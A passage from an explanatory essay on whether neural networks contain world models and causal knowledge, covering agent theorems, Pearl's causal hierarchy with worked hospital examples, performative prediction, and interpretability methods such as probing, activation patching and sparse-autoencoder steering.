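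### Agents that succeed at many goals

A better argument for internal models of the world applies to agents, which choose actions, and not to systems that only predict. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it chooses nearly as well as possible across a wide range of changes to that environment. Their theorem assumes that the agent's choice affects its reward but not the other relevant variables, that the best choice depends on those variables, and that the agent learns what has changed.

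A farmer deciding whether to spray a crop shows how the proof works. Spraying is worthwhile if more than half the plants have a fungus, and a share $p$ have it naturally. An experimenter infects a random fraction $q$ of the plants and tells the farmer, so the infected share becomes $q + (1-q)p$. If the farmer starts spraying when $q$ reaches 0.375, then $0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5$, so the farmer's choices imply that $p$ is 0.2. The experimenter can repeat this while fixing other variables, such as humidity, to find which of them affect the fungus and by how much. The recovered model is exact if the farmer always chooses perfectly and approximate otherwise.

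Richens, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace success under interventions with success at many goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, by rules that do not change. For every goal $\psi$ made up of at most $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be close to the best possible:

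$$P(\psi \mid \text{agent}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\psi \mid \pi)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible ways of acting and $\delta$ is the agent's permitted shortfall.

The proof treats an agent's choices as bets from which an observer can infer probabilities. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to find out that probability. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by having the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes or by having it open more than $k$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these options. When $k$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so a good agent chooses that. When $k$ is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches. The observer infers from the switch at 7 out of 10 that the probability is about 0.7.

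More pushes give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a complete table of transition probabilities. An imperfect agent may choose the worse bet only when the two bets are nearly equal, which limits the error in the estimate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe the whole state and to random behaviour.

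The theorem is sound, but it uses "contain" in a weak sense. An observer can calculate the table from the agent's choices, but this does not show that any identifiable part of the agent stores it. The table also records what follows each action, but not why. The assumption of competence is very demanding, because the agent must do well at every goal up to a certain length. Richens, Everitt and colleagues themselves say that assuming near-optimal behaviour under interventions amounts to assuming a causal model from the start.

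The theorem does not apply to the orbit network, which has no actions or goals. The taxi networks come closer to meeting its conditions, but their trouble with detours shows that they lacked the general competence it requires, despite their success on ordinary routes.

### Language models as physicists

Language models, unlike a network trained only on orbits, have physics textbooks in their training data. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the strength of the force at ten of them, but did not tell the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

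Newer tests let models run experiments in simulated worlds with invented laws. In one example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments and correctly found an attraction proportional to $1/r$ instead of $1/r^2$. The test evaluates the law that a model writes as code, and a language model separately grades the written explanation out of 10.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) requires a model to identify every law, including the conditions that trigger it, well enough to predict the results of all permitted interventions. Matching a few observed outcomes is not enough. This tests discovery, so it does not show what a network learns from being trained to predict.

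### Which successes count

Yuan and Liu prove that, under certain technical assumptions, a learner can recover a law to any desired accuracy if and only if every two different candidate laws would give different results in at least one permitted experiment. By the same reasoning, a network's success supports a claim about its structure only if a network without that structure would probably have failed.

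High accuracy on new cases from the same source is evidence that a model has learned a regularity, such as the shape of an orbit, but not that it has learned the force that produces the orbit, because a network that only continues ellipses would also be accurate. Completing a taxi trip after many detours is better evidence that a model has learned a map, because memorised routes are of little use once the taxi has left them. Correctly predicting an orbit around a much heavier star would be similarly good evidence that a model has learned a force law, if the training data contained no such stars.

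Even a demanding test supports only the part of a model's structure that it examines. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets and the moon accurately, but, as Teoh and colleagues note, it implied that the moon was sometimes twice as close to the earth as at other times. The moon would then have looked twice as wide when it was closest. Astronomers could discover this error by comparing the moon's apparent size on different nights, but not by checking its predicted positions, even for centuries.

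## What observational data leave open about the effects of action

A hospital predicts recovery partly to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes the outcome. A network that only forecasts recovery can use any regularity in the records. A network that guides treatment must correctly predict what would happen if doctors chose differently, and records of their past choices may not be enough to determine that.

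### Seeing and setting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of an outcome $Y$ among the cases in which $X$ happens to have the value $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability $Y$ would have if someone set $X$ to $x$ in every case. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines both with a structural causal model, which has an equation that calculates each recorded variable from its causes, some of which may be unrecorded. An intervention replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged.

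Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, half of them severe cases. Doctors treated 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The treated patients did worse overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with. But among the severe cases, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher for treated patients than for untreated ones, and the same was true among the mild cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. They call severity a confounder because it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

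To find out what would happen if doctors treated everyone, an analyst takes the recovery rate at each level of severity $z$ and weights it by how common that level is among all patients:

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, and treating no one gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. The 58% in the table uses the same 50% and 90% recovery rates for treated patients but weights them differently, because 80% of the treated patients are severe cases: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

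*How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2025) sets out the conditions this adjustment depends on. Among patients of equal severity, the doctors' choice of treatment must have been unrelated to the patients' prospects. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving the treatment and some of not receiving it. A patient's recorded outcome must be the one that the same treatment would produce if someone assigned it. The patients in question must come from the same population.

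If the records omit severity, the adjustment is impossible. A network trained on treatment alone would learn recovery rates of 58% and 72%, which are correct predictions as long as doctors keep prescribing as they do now. But the same rates would come from a hospital where everyone is equally ill, doctors decide by coin toss, and the drug lowers the recovery rate by 14 percentage points. The records cannot distinguish the two hospitals, and adding a million patients would only make the estimates of the two rates more precise.

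The records still limit how large the effect could be. If doctors had treated everyone, the 290 treated patients who recovered would still have recovered, and anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated patients might have. Treating everyone would therefore give a recovery rate between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, treating no one would give a rate between 36% and 86%, so the effect of the treatment lies between −57 and +43 percentage points. If managers ignored this uncertainty and stopped the treatment in the hope of a 72% recovery rate, recovery would fall from the present 65% to 60%.

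The error can also occur in the opposite direction. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug that saves people with a natural resistance to a disease and kills people without it. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant people have. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet giving it to everyone would save only 25%, while giving it to no one would save 40%. The drug looks good in the records because the doctors chose well which patients should take it. Their choices save 44%, more than either uniform policy.

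### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. An observational question is, for example, how likely recovery is among patients who took a drug. An interventional question is how likely recovery would be if everyone took the drug. A counterfactual question is whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that facts at one level of the causal hierarchy almost never determine all the facts at a higher one, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. Observational facts never determine all the facts about interventions, because for any causal model, some other model gives exactly the same observational probabilities but a different result for at least one intervention. Interventional facts do determine all the counterfactual facts in some models, but these exceptions have measure zero, so a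 causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

One of their examples shows how two models can fit the same records. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and half of each group recovers. The obvious explanation is that the drug does nothing, but there could also be four equally common kinds of patient. Of the two kinds who take the drug, one always recovers and the other never does. Of the two who don't, one always recovers and the other would recover only with the drug. The records would look the same, but in this second case giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the fourth kind would then recover too.

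A randomised trial would detect that difference but might miss another. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example in which an outcome occurs half the time whichever value an experimenter sets. If a drug trial came out like this, the drug might affect nobody, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial alone could not show which, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

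The theorem concerns what follows from the probabilities alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result for causal inference. If an analyst also assumes that severity is the only confounder, the 70% and the 60% follow from the hospital's records. The theorem does not imply that every causal question stays open or that observational estimates are usually far from the truth. It is also consistent with the theorems according to which sufficiently capable agents contain world models, because those agents act.

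Checking the added assumptions is the harder problem. Ibeling and Icard prove that any assumption that generally allows inferences from experiments to counterfactuals is statistically unverifiable. Inferences from observation to intervention are easier to check, since someone can run the experiment and see whether recovery is 70%.

Even then, people have to agree on what counts as running the experiment. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, distinguish an intervention, which is an operation on a mathematical model, from the action an experimenter performs in the world. Suppose the hospital orders its doctors to treat everyone and only 62% recover. A defender of the 70% figure could reply that the order also overworked the nurses, so it was not an intervention on treatment alone. The defender may be right. But if the defender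 accepts an action as the right intervention only when it changes nothing except what the model allows, the test becomes circular, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that every model that fits the observations would then pass. To avoid this, the experimenters can specify in advance which actions count, as the protocol of a good trial does.

### Asthma and the limits of prediction

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The best model, a neural network, scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

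The rule reflected the treatment these patients were already getting, usually in intensive care, so a hospital that followed it would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients because nobody could tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, relates this kind of failure to four successive choices behind an ordinary machine-learning study. Researchers choose numbers over narrative, probability models over other mathematics, prediction over explanation, and cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out portions of the data) over a test in the field. Each choice is subject to the limits of the earlier ones. If severity is badly measured in a hospital's records, careful testing on held-out patients cannot correct the error.

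The asthma problem comes from choosing prediction over explanation. Many different sets of variables can predict an outcome equally well. Malik cites an example from economics, in which Mullainathan and Spiess applied the same method to random subsets of a large American housing survey. The method selected very different variables each time, although the predictions were equally good. Someone who treated the selected variables as causes would reach different conclusions about what to do, depending on the subset.

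This danger remains even when people can follow every step of a model. The statistician Leo Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One of its branches was for District N, and afterwards he heard a judge remark that the people there had been dragging their feet. Malik notes that the tree could not support this conclusion, because the district might have had fewer resources.

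Relying on correlations can also make predictions less accurate. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from people's Google searches, and its developers had tested it properly on held-out periods. But it had partly learned to detect winter, which usually coincides with flu, and it missed the flu pandemic that began in spring 2009.

Malik accepts that prediction is sometimes enough to decide how to act. In an example from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. The forecast is enough because everyone already knows what an umbrella does and that carrying one does not affect the weather. Prediction is enough to decide whom to treat for pneumonia only if doctors already know what the treatment does for each kind of patient.

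### Why the better predictor can be the worse guide

If a network includes treatment among its inputs, an analyst can try to estimate the treatment's effect by entering a patient's record twice, once as treated and once as untreated, and subtracting one prediction from the other. Doutreligne and Varoquaux show that the most accurate network can be the wrong choice for estimating the effect, even when the records include every confounder.

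For example, suppose model A ignores treatment and predicts that, of the hospital's 1,000 patients, 50% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones will recover. It is exactly right for the 400 treated severe cases and the 400 untreated mild ones, and off by 10 points for the other 200 patients. Model B uses treatment, but its predictions are 5 points too high for everyone. Model A's errors add 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0020 to the mean squared error, and model B's add 0.05² = 0.0025. Model A is therefore the better predictor, even though it implies that the treatment has no effect and model B gives the correct effect of 10 points.

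Mean squared error is a poor guide to how well a model estimates a treatment's effect because it gives little weight to rare combinations, such as severe cases that went untreated, even though these cases show what happens without the treatment. In a simulation by Doutreligne and Varoquaux, a flexible model predicted the outcome better than a linear model but estimated the effect worse. Few of the sickest patients were untreated, and the flexible model's predictions for them relied too heavily on data from treated patients.

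They recommend choosing between models by a different score, the R-risk:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((Y - m(X)) - (A - e(X))\,\tau_f(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

$X$ is the patient's record before treatment, and $A$ is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. $m(X)$ is the average outcome for patients with that record, $e(X)$ is their chance of being treated, and $\tau_f(X)$ is the effect that model $f$ implies. In a good model, this effect should account for why patients who got more treatment than usual for their condition did better or worse than usual. Apart from a term that is the same for every model, the R-risk equals the average of $e(1-e)$ times the squared error in the effect. This average is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0016 for model A and zero for model B, so the R-risk correctly ranks B as better.

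In tests on simulated data and three datasets built from real patients' characteristics, the mean squared error was the worst way to choose a model, and the R-risk was the best on average. But the R-risk cannot detect an unrecorded confounder or determine which variables to include. Adding more variables can make an estimate worse if they include colliders, which are effects of two different causes. Varoquaux warns against these elsewhere. For example, if people enter a hospital because of either flu or a broken leg, patients there without flu are more likely to have a broken leg, even if the two are unrelated outside the hospital.

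### Observational estimates and randomised trials

Simulations cannot show how often real records contain the right confounders. To find out, researchers have to compare observational estimates with randomised trials of the same intervention. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, did this for 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, where all three worked full-time or part-time. In each experiment, Facebook withheld an advertiser's ads from a random group of users. The researchers then tried to recover the effect without the random comparison, using over 5,000 recorded features of each user.

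They used two methods, matching and double machine learning. Matching compares people who saw the ads with similar people who did not. Double machine learning uses the features to predict who will see the ads and who will respond, then measures the relation between the errors in the two predictions, much as the R-risk does. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ads increased each kind of response.

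| Response | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method still overstated the typical effect by a factor of about three to five. Errors this large arise easily when effects are small. If ads raise the share of people who buy from 1% to 1.05%, the true lift is 5%, but a comparison group that would buy at a rate of 0.85% without ads makes it appear to be 24%. Facebook's system also chooses whom to show an ad partly by predicting who will respond, so the people who see it already differ from those who don't in how likely they are to buy.

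Estimates from medical data have matched experiments more closely. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82, and 66% of the database estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. Chance affects both kinds of study, so 100% agreement is the wrong standard. A second trial of the same size would give an estimate within the first one's interval only about 83% of the time.

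The researchers could closely imitate 16 of the trials, with similar patients, doses and outcomes. For those, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of the estimates fell within the interval. For the other 16, the correlation was 0.53. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from asking a slightly different question rather than from confounding. However, the researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results, and they had picked trials that seemed possible to imitate with insurance data, so the figures probably make observational research as a whole look more accurate than it is.

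The difference between the two fields probably comes more from the choice being studied than from the amount of data. The medical project generally compared patients taking different drugs for the same condition. A doctor's choice between two similar drugs reveals less about a patient's prospects than the choice to treat at all, and less than an algorithm's choice of whom to show an advertisement reveals about how that person will respond.

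### Where the missing information can come from

The theorem still allows several ways of learning about interventions without a new experiment. One is to assume something about how causes work. Ibeling and Icard mention that observational data are enough to recover the whole causal model when each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, no two variables share an unrecorded cause, and the noise does not follow a bell curve.

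A small example shows why the shape of the noise matters. Let $X$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and let $Y$ be $X$ plus independent noise that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For any value of $X$, the possible values of $Y$ cover a range of length 1, but the range of possible $X$ values depends on $Y$. If $Y$ is 5, $X$ can be anything from 4 to 5, but if $Y$ is 11, $X$ must be 10. So $X$ cannot be a multiple of $Y$ plus noise independent of $Y$, and only a model in which $X$ causes $Y$ fits. If $X$ and the noise both had bell-shaped distributions, both directions would fit. The method is only as reliable as its assumptions that there are no hidden confounders and that the effects add up.

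Natural experiments depend less on assumptions about the form of the equations. Suppose delayed deliveries sometimes leave the hospital short of the drug. On ordinary days doctors treat 50% of patients and 65% recover. On days with a shortage they treat 30% and 63% recover. The treatment rate falls by 20 percentage points and the recovery rate by 2, so the estimated effect of the drug is 2/20, or 10 percentage points, which is correct even though nobody recorded severity. This assumes that delays are unrelated to how ill the patients are and affect recovery only through this drug.

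In 1990 the economist Joshua Angrist used the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era to estimate how military service affected earnings. The lottery made some men more likely to serve because of their birthdays. He estimated that in the early 1980s white veterans earned about 15% less than they would have without serving. This estimate applies most directly to men whose behaviour the lottery changed, and less directly to men who would have volunteered anyway.

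Language models can also learn about interventions from reports of experiments in their training text. A sentence stating that patients assigned to a drug recovered more often gives them information about an intervention, even though they received it passively. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because someone else did the intervening. Zečević and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models may only repeat such facts. But in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained passively to imitate recorded experiments could later experiment for themselves and discover causal links absent from the training data. Still, reports cannot settle the effect of a treatment that nobody has tested, and a model trained on them will also absorb the mistakes of badly run trials.

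In all these cases, someone has to supply knowledge that the hospital's records lack. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums this up as "no causes in, no causes out". In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) defends the broader claim that no inference from data is free of theory. A researcher needs a concept of a thing even to count two events as instances of it.

Andrews also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that if every possible continuation of the data is equally likely, no learning procedure predicts new cases better than any other. For example, after the sequence 1, 1, 1, half of the possible worlds continue with 1 and half with 0. A procedure that predicts 1 does well only because the actual world has regularities that suit the procedure.

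A case from genetics shows what can happen when researchers ignore their assumptions. Biologists often measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, compress the results into a two-dimensional plot, and interpret the clusters as cell types. The supposed advantage is that the data determine the clusters, rather than the researchers' hypotheses. When Chari and Pachter applied the procedure to a known shape, the plot hid that shape and introduced groupings it did not contain.

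Andrews is right that data always need interpretation, but this does not refute Termine and colleagues' more modest claim that engineers can build an accurate network without a theory of its subject. Assuming that future patients will resemble past ones is not a theory of pneumonia. The hospital example also suggests that, contrary to Andrews's view, we can sometimes rank inferences as more theoretical or more empirical. Predicting recovery requires patients and doctors to go on as before, while estimating the effect of treatment from the same records also requires knowing what influenced the doctors' choices. Andrews's argument is therefore strongest for models meant to guide action.

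### Models that change what they predict

Using a model is itself an intervention. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcomes that it is about. Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution of cases. In their definition, the distribution $D(\theta)$ depends on the settings $\theta$ of the model in use, and the error that matters is the performative risk:

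$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[L(Z; \theta)]$$

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on those data would then leave it unchanged.

Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers who seem likely to default, and the higher payments cause more defaults. When the bank predicts a default rate of $\theta$, the actual rate is $0.2 + 0.5\theta$. Before the bank uses a model, 20% of borrowers default. A model trained on those defaults predicts 20%, but 30% then default. After retraining, it predicts 30%, and 35% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both approach 40%. At 40% the prediction is stable and exactly right, but half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction.

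In this example, the expected squared error of a prediction $\theta$ is $0.2 + 0.1\theta$, so a prediction of zero has a lower error (0.20) than the stable prediction (0.24). Predicting zero is wrong about the 20% of borrowers who still default, but it also leads to fewer defaults, which makes outcomes easier to predict. We can't tell from these errors which policy is better for borrowers or for the bank.

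De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that using a model in a public institution normally changes the outcomes it predicts. When a prosecutor's office uses scores to decide which cases to pursue, the scores affect which witnesses investigators interview and therefore which cases become strong. De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that people should judge a model by whether its use improves on what the institution did before, rather than by whether it represents the world correctly. They also want every model to be tested on data from after its training period, because shuffling past and future cases together hides these changes.

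This is a sensible standard for an institution, but applying it still requires causal inference. If more prosecutions succeed in the year after an office adopts a model, the cause might be a new law or a larger budget. To find out whether the model helped, the office has to estimate what would have happened without it, for instance by introducing it first in some randomly chosen districts.

Checking a model's accuracy after deployment does not establish whether using it harms patients. In *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm patients while continuing to rank them well by risk. In one of their examples, doctors use tumour growth rate to predict survival in advanced cancer, so that they can spare patients who are unlikely to live long the side effects of radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours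 may respond best to radiotherapy, so the model could lead doctors to withhold it from the patients it would help most.

As an invented example, suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours and that everyone gets radiotherapy. Six months later, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours are alive, and 40% of those with fast-growing ones. The model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Doctors then stop treating the fast-growing tumours, and survival in that group falls to 10%. The model now ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor about 81% of the time. Its score has improved because withholding treatment caused more deaths among the patients it already rated as less likely to survive.

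Calibration would reveal the change in this example, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 10% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. A helpful model can therefore look worse over time. If doctors give extra care to patients with a high predicted risk of death and save many of them, fewer die than the model predicted, so its calibration worsens because it helped. To find out whether the model helps, the hospital needs to compare outcomes with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

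### Looping effects

People can also respond to being classified. Experts define a kind of person, and the people they classify learn about the definition and change how they act or see themselves. The experts then have to revise what they believed about the kind. Hacking, whose realism about electrons rested on their use as tools, called this a looping effect in his later work on the human sciences. He called such kinds interactive and contrasted them with indifferent kinds such as quarks, which do not respond to being classified.

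Hacking's most detailed example is multiple personality. In 1972 psychiatrists regarded it as a rare curiosity, but within ten years some were describing an epidemic. Early patients typically had two or three personalities, and about a decade later the average was 17. He thought that patients and therapists had learned from earlier cases what the disorder was supposed to be like. He did not conclude that the patients were pretending or that their suffering was unreal.

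Things other than people also change in response to how people treat them. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to the drugs that doctors prescribe. Hacking answered that awareness of being classified plays no part in how bacteria change. The mechanisms do differ, but the difference matters less for prediction, because a forecast based on old data can fail for both people and bacteria.

Hacking's idea extends to predictive models, though he was not writing about them. Suppose a school uses a network to label some pupils "disengaged". A pupil who hears about the label may give up or work harder. Teachers may start to notice and record signs of disengagement that they used to overlook. The next network then learns from different behaviour and a different idea of disengagement. The definition of performative prediction covers the change in behaviour, but it relies on the outcome having a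 fixed meaning.

Malik describes a related problem with credit scores. Creditworthiness is not a physical quantity, so lenders must use proxies such as payment history. Once borrowers know the proxies, some will improve them without becoming more likely to repay. Malik connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Goodhart's law describes a label becoming a worse measure of what it was meant to capture, whereas looping can also make people fit the label better. The school's network could become more accurate each year because pupils had come to fit its description of them. Its accuracy would then be poor evidence that disengaged pupils were a distinct group before anyone used the label. Records from before the school adopted the network would be better evidence, if teachers had noted the same behaviour then.

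## Does steering a network show that its internal features are real?

An engineer can run a network twice on the same input and change a single number inside it the second time, whereas a school cannot find out how a pupil would have behaved without the label "disengaged". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network as a structural causal model, in which an equation calculates each layer from the one before. The input and the intervention determine the output, so any difference between the two runs comes from the change. Few experimenters have this much control, so if intervention can justify belief in things that nobody can see, as Hacking argued, it should be able to do so here.

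Features are directions or patterns in a network's activations that researchers associate with a concept, such as coffee or deception. Philosophers have already applied Hacking's argument to a similar case, representations in the brain. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, discusses Thomson and Piccinini (2018) and Nanay (2022), who argue that neuroscientists' experiments on these representations give us a reason to believe in them that doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. Extending the argument from brains to features in trained networks is a further step.

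Drayson replies that observing a neuron fire is not the same as observing a representation, because not all neural activity represents something. To call the firing a representation, a neuroscientist has to show that it has content and plays a suitable role, which takes theory. The same difficulty arises for networks, where nobody doubts that the activations exist or that engineers can change them, but there is doubt about whether to describe them as a "coffee feature".

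### Probes and patches

The simplest way to look for a feature is to train a probe on a network's activations, as researchers did with the orbit networks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a probe that reads layer 12 of a language model and estimates the chance that a text is positive in tone:

$$\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

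Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's settings, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe classifies 92% of new texts correctly, layer 12 contains information about tone, but the network may not use it.

Probes can identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with over 97% accuracy. But similar probes can also learn labels that researchers assign at random, so some of that accuracy may come from the probes memorising labels. When Elazar and colleagues removed the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on, BERT still predicted words almost as well as before.

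Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information it encodes. Suppose a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, then "Kristi gave it to", and predicts "Juana". The researcher also runs the model on a version in which Juana gives the mango, so the right answer is "Kristi", and saves the activations. The researcher then repeats the original run but replaces one component's activations with the saved ones. If the prediction changes to "Kristi", that component carries information about who gave what to whom. This fits the definition of a cause in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), under which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

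A successful patch does not show that the model needs the component. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science*, a guide to standards of evidence in this field, points out that researchers who studied this task in a small language model found backup components that took over when they switched off the usual ones.

### The Othello experiments

The best-known case of reading and then editing a network's internal state comes from the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on about 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of the squares played, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%.

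Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares on the trained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, they picked 1,000 positions and changed one square in each. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the altered board, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the right moves for those boards, because they could not occur in its training games.

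In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well after all if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The player to move alternates, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. The network's way of sorting the discs was as simple as the researchers' but different, and the first probes had been trained on the wrong labels.

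These results are strong evidence that the network keeps track of discs and uses them to choose moves. They do not show that it stores the whole board as a person would. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello also tend to treat positions alike when they allow the same moves.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers could check the Othello probes because they knew what a board is. Nobody has a list of everything a language model might keep track of, and examining single units helps little because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction spread across many units.

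A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these directions. An encoder $\phi$ turns the activations $a$ into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder $\psi$ tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a - \psi(\phi(a))\rVert^2\big] + \lambda \lVert \phi(a)\rVert_1$$

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises large entries in the list, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry that remains is a candidate feature, and the decoder gives it a direction. Researchers cannot inspect all the features by hand, since the AI company Anthropic has used up to 34 million for one model. Instead, another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a label for it.

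Steering means pushing the activations along a direction $v$ during a run:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Anthropic's researchers held a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" at five times its highest normal value and asked the model how to get to a nearby grocery store, its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Researchers can also get a direction without an autoencoder, by subtracting the average activations for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it.

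Anthropic uses steering to check its feature labels as well as to control the model. If turning up a feature labelled "coffee" makes the model write about coffee, the label seems right.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce these results on Llama 3.1, an open model, using autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. Much of it worked. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", became active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they turned it up, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. A feature for regret and mourning made the model give a sad ending to "The best thing that ever happened to me was".

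Other labels were wrong. A feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned this feature down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about wine and coffee, did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". A feature labelled as references to climate change was active on over 96% of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

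They rightly take such cases as a warning against treating features as human concepts. But the coffin case is also evidence that the feature is real. The feature responded to "coff", and turning it down suppressed "coff", so reading and steering gave consistent results that conflicted only with the label. The model could still write about coffins, but without using that word. Hacking held that an entity can be real even if the theories about it are false, and the same reasoning applies to a feature with a false label.

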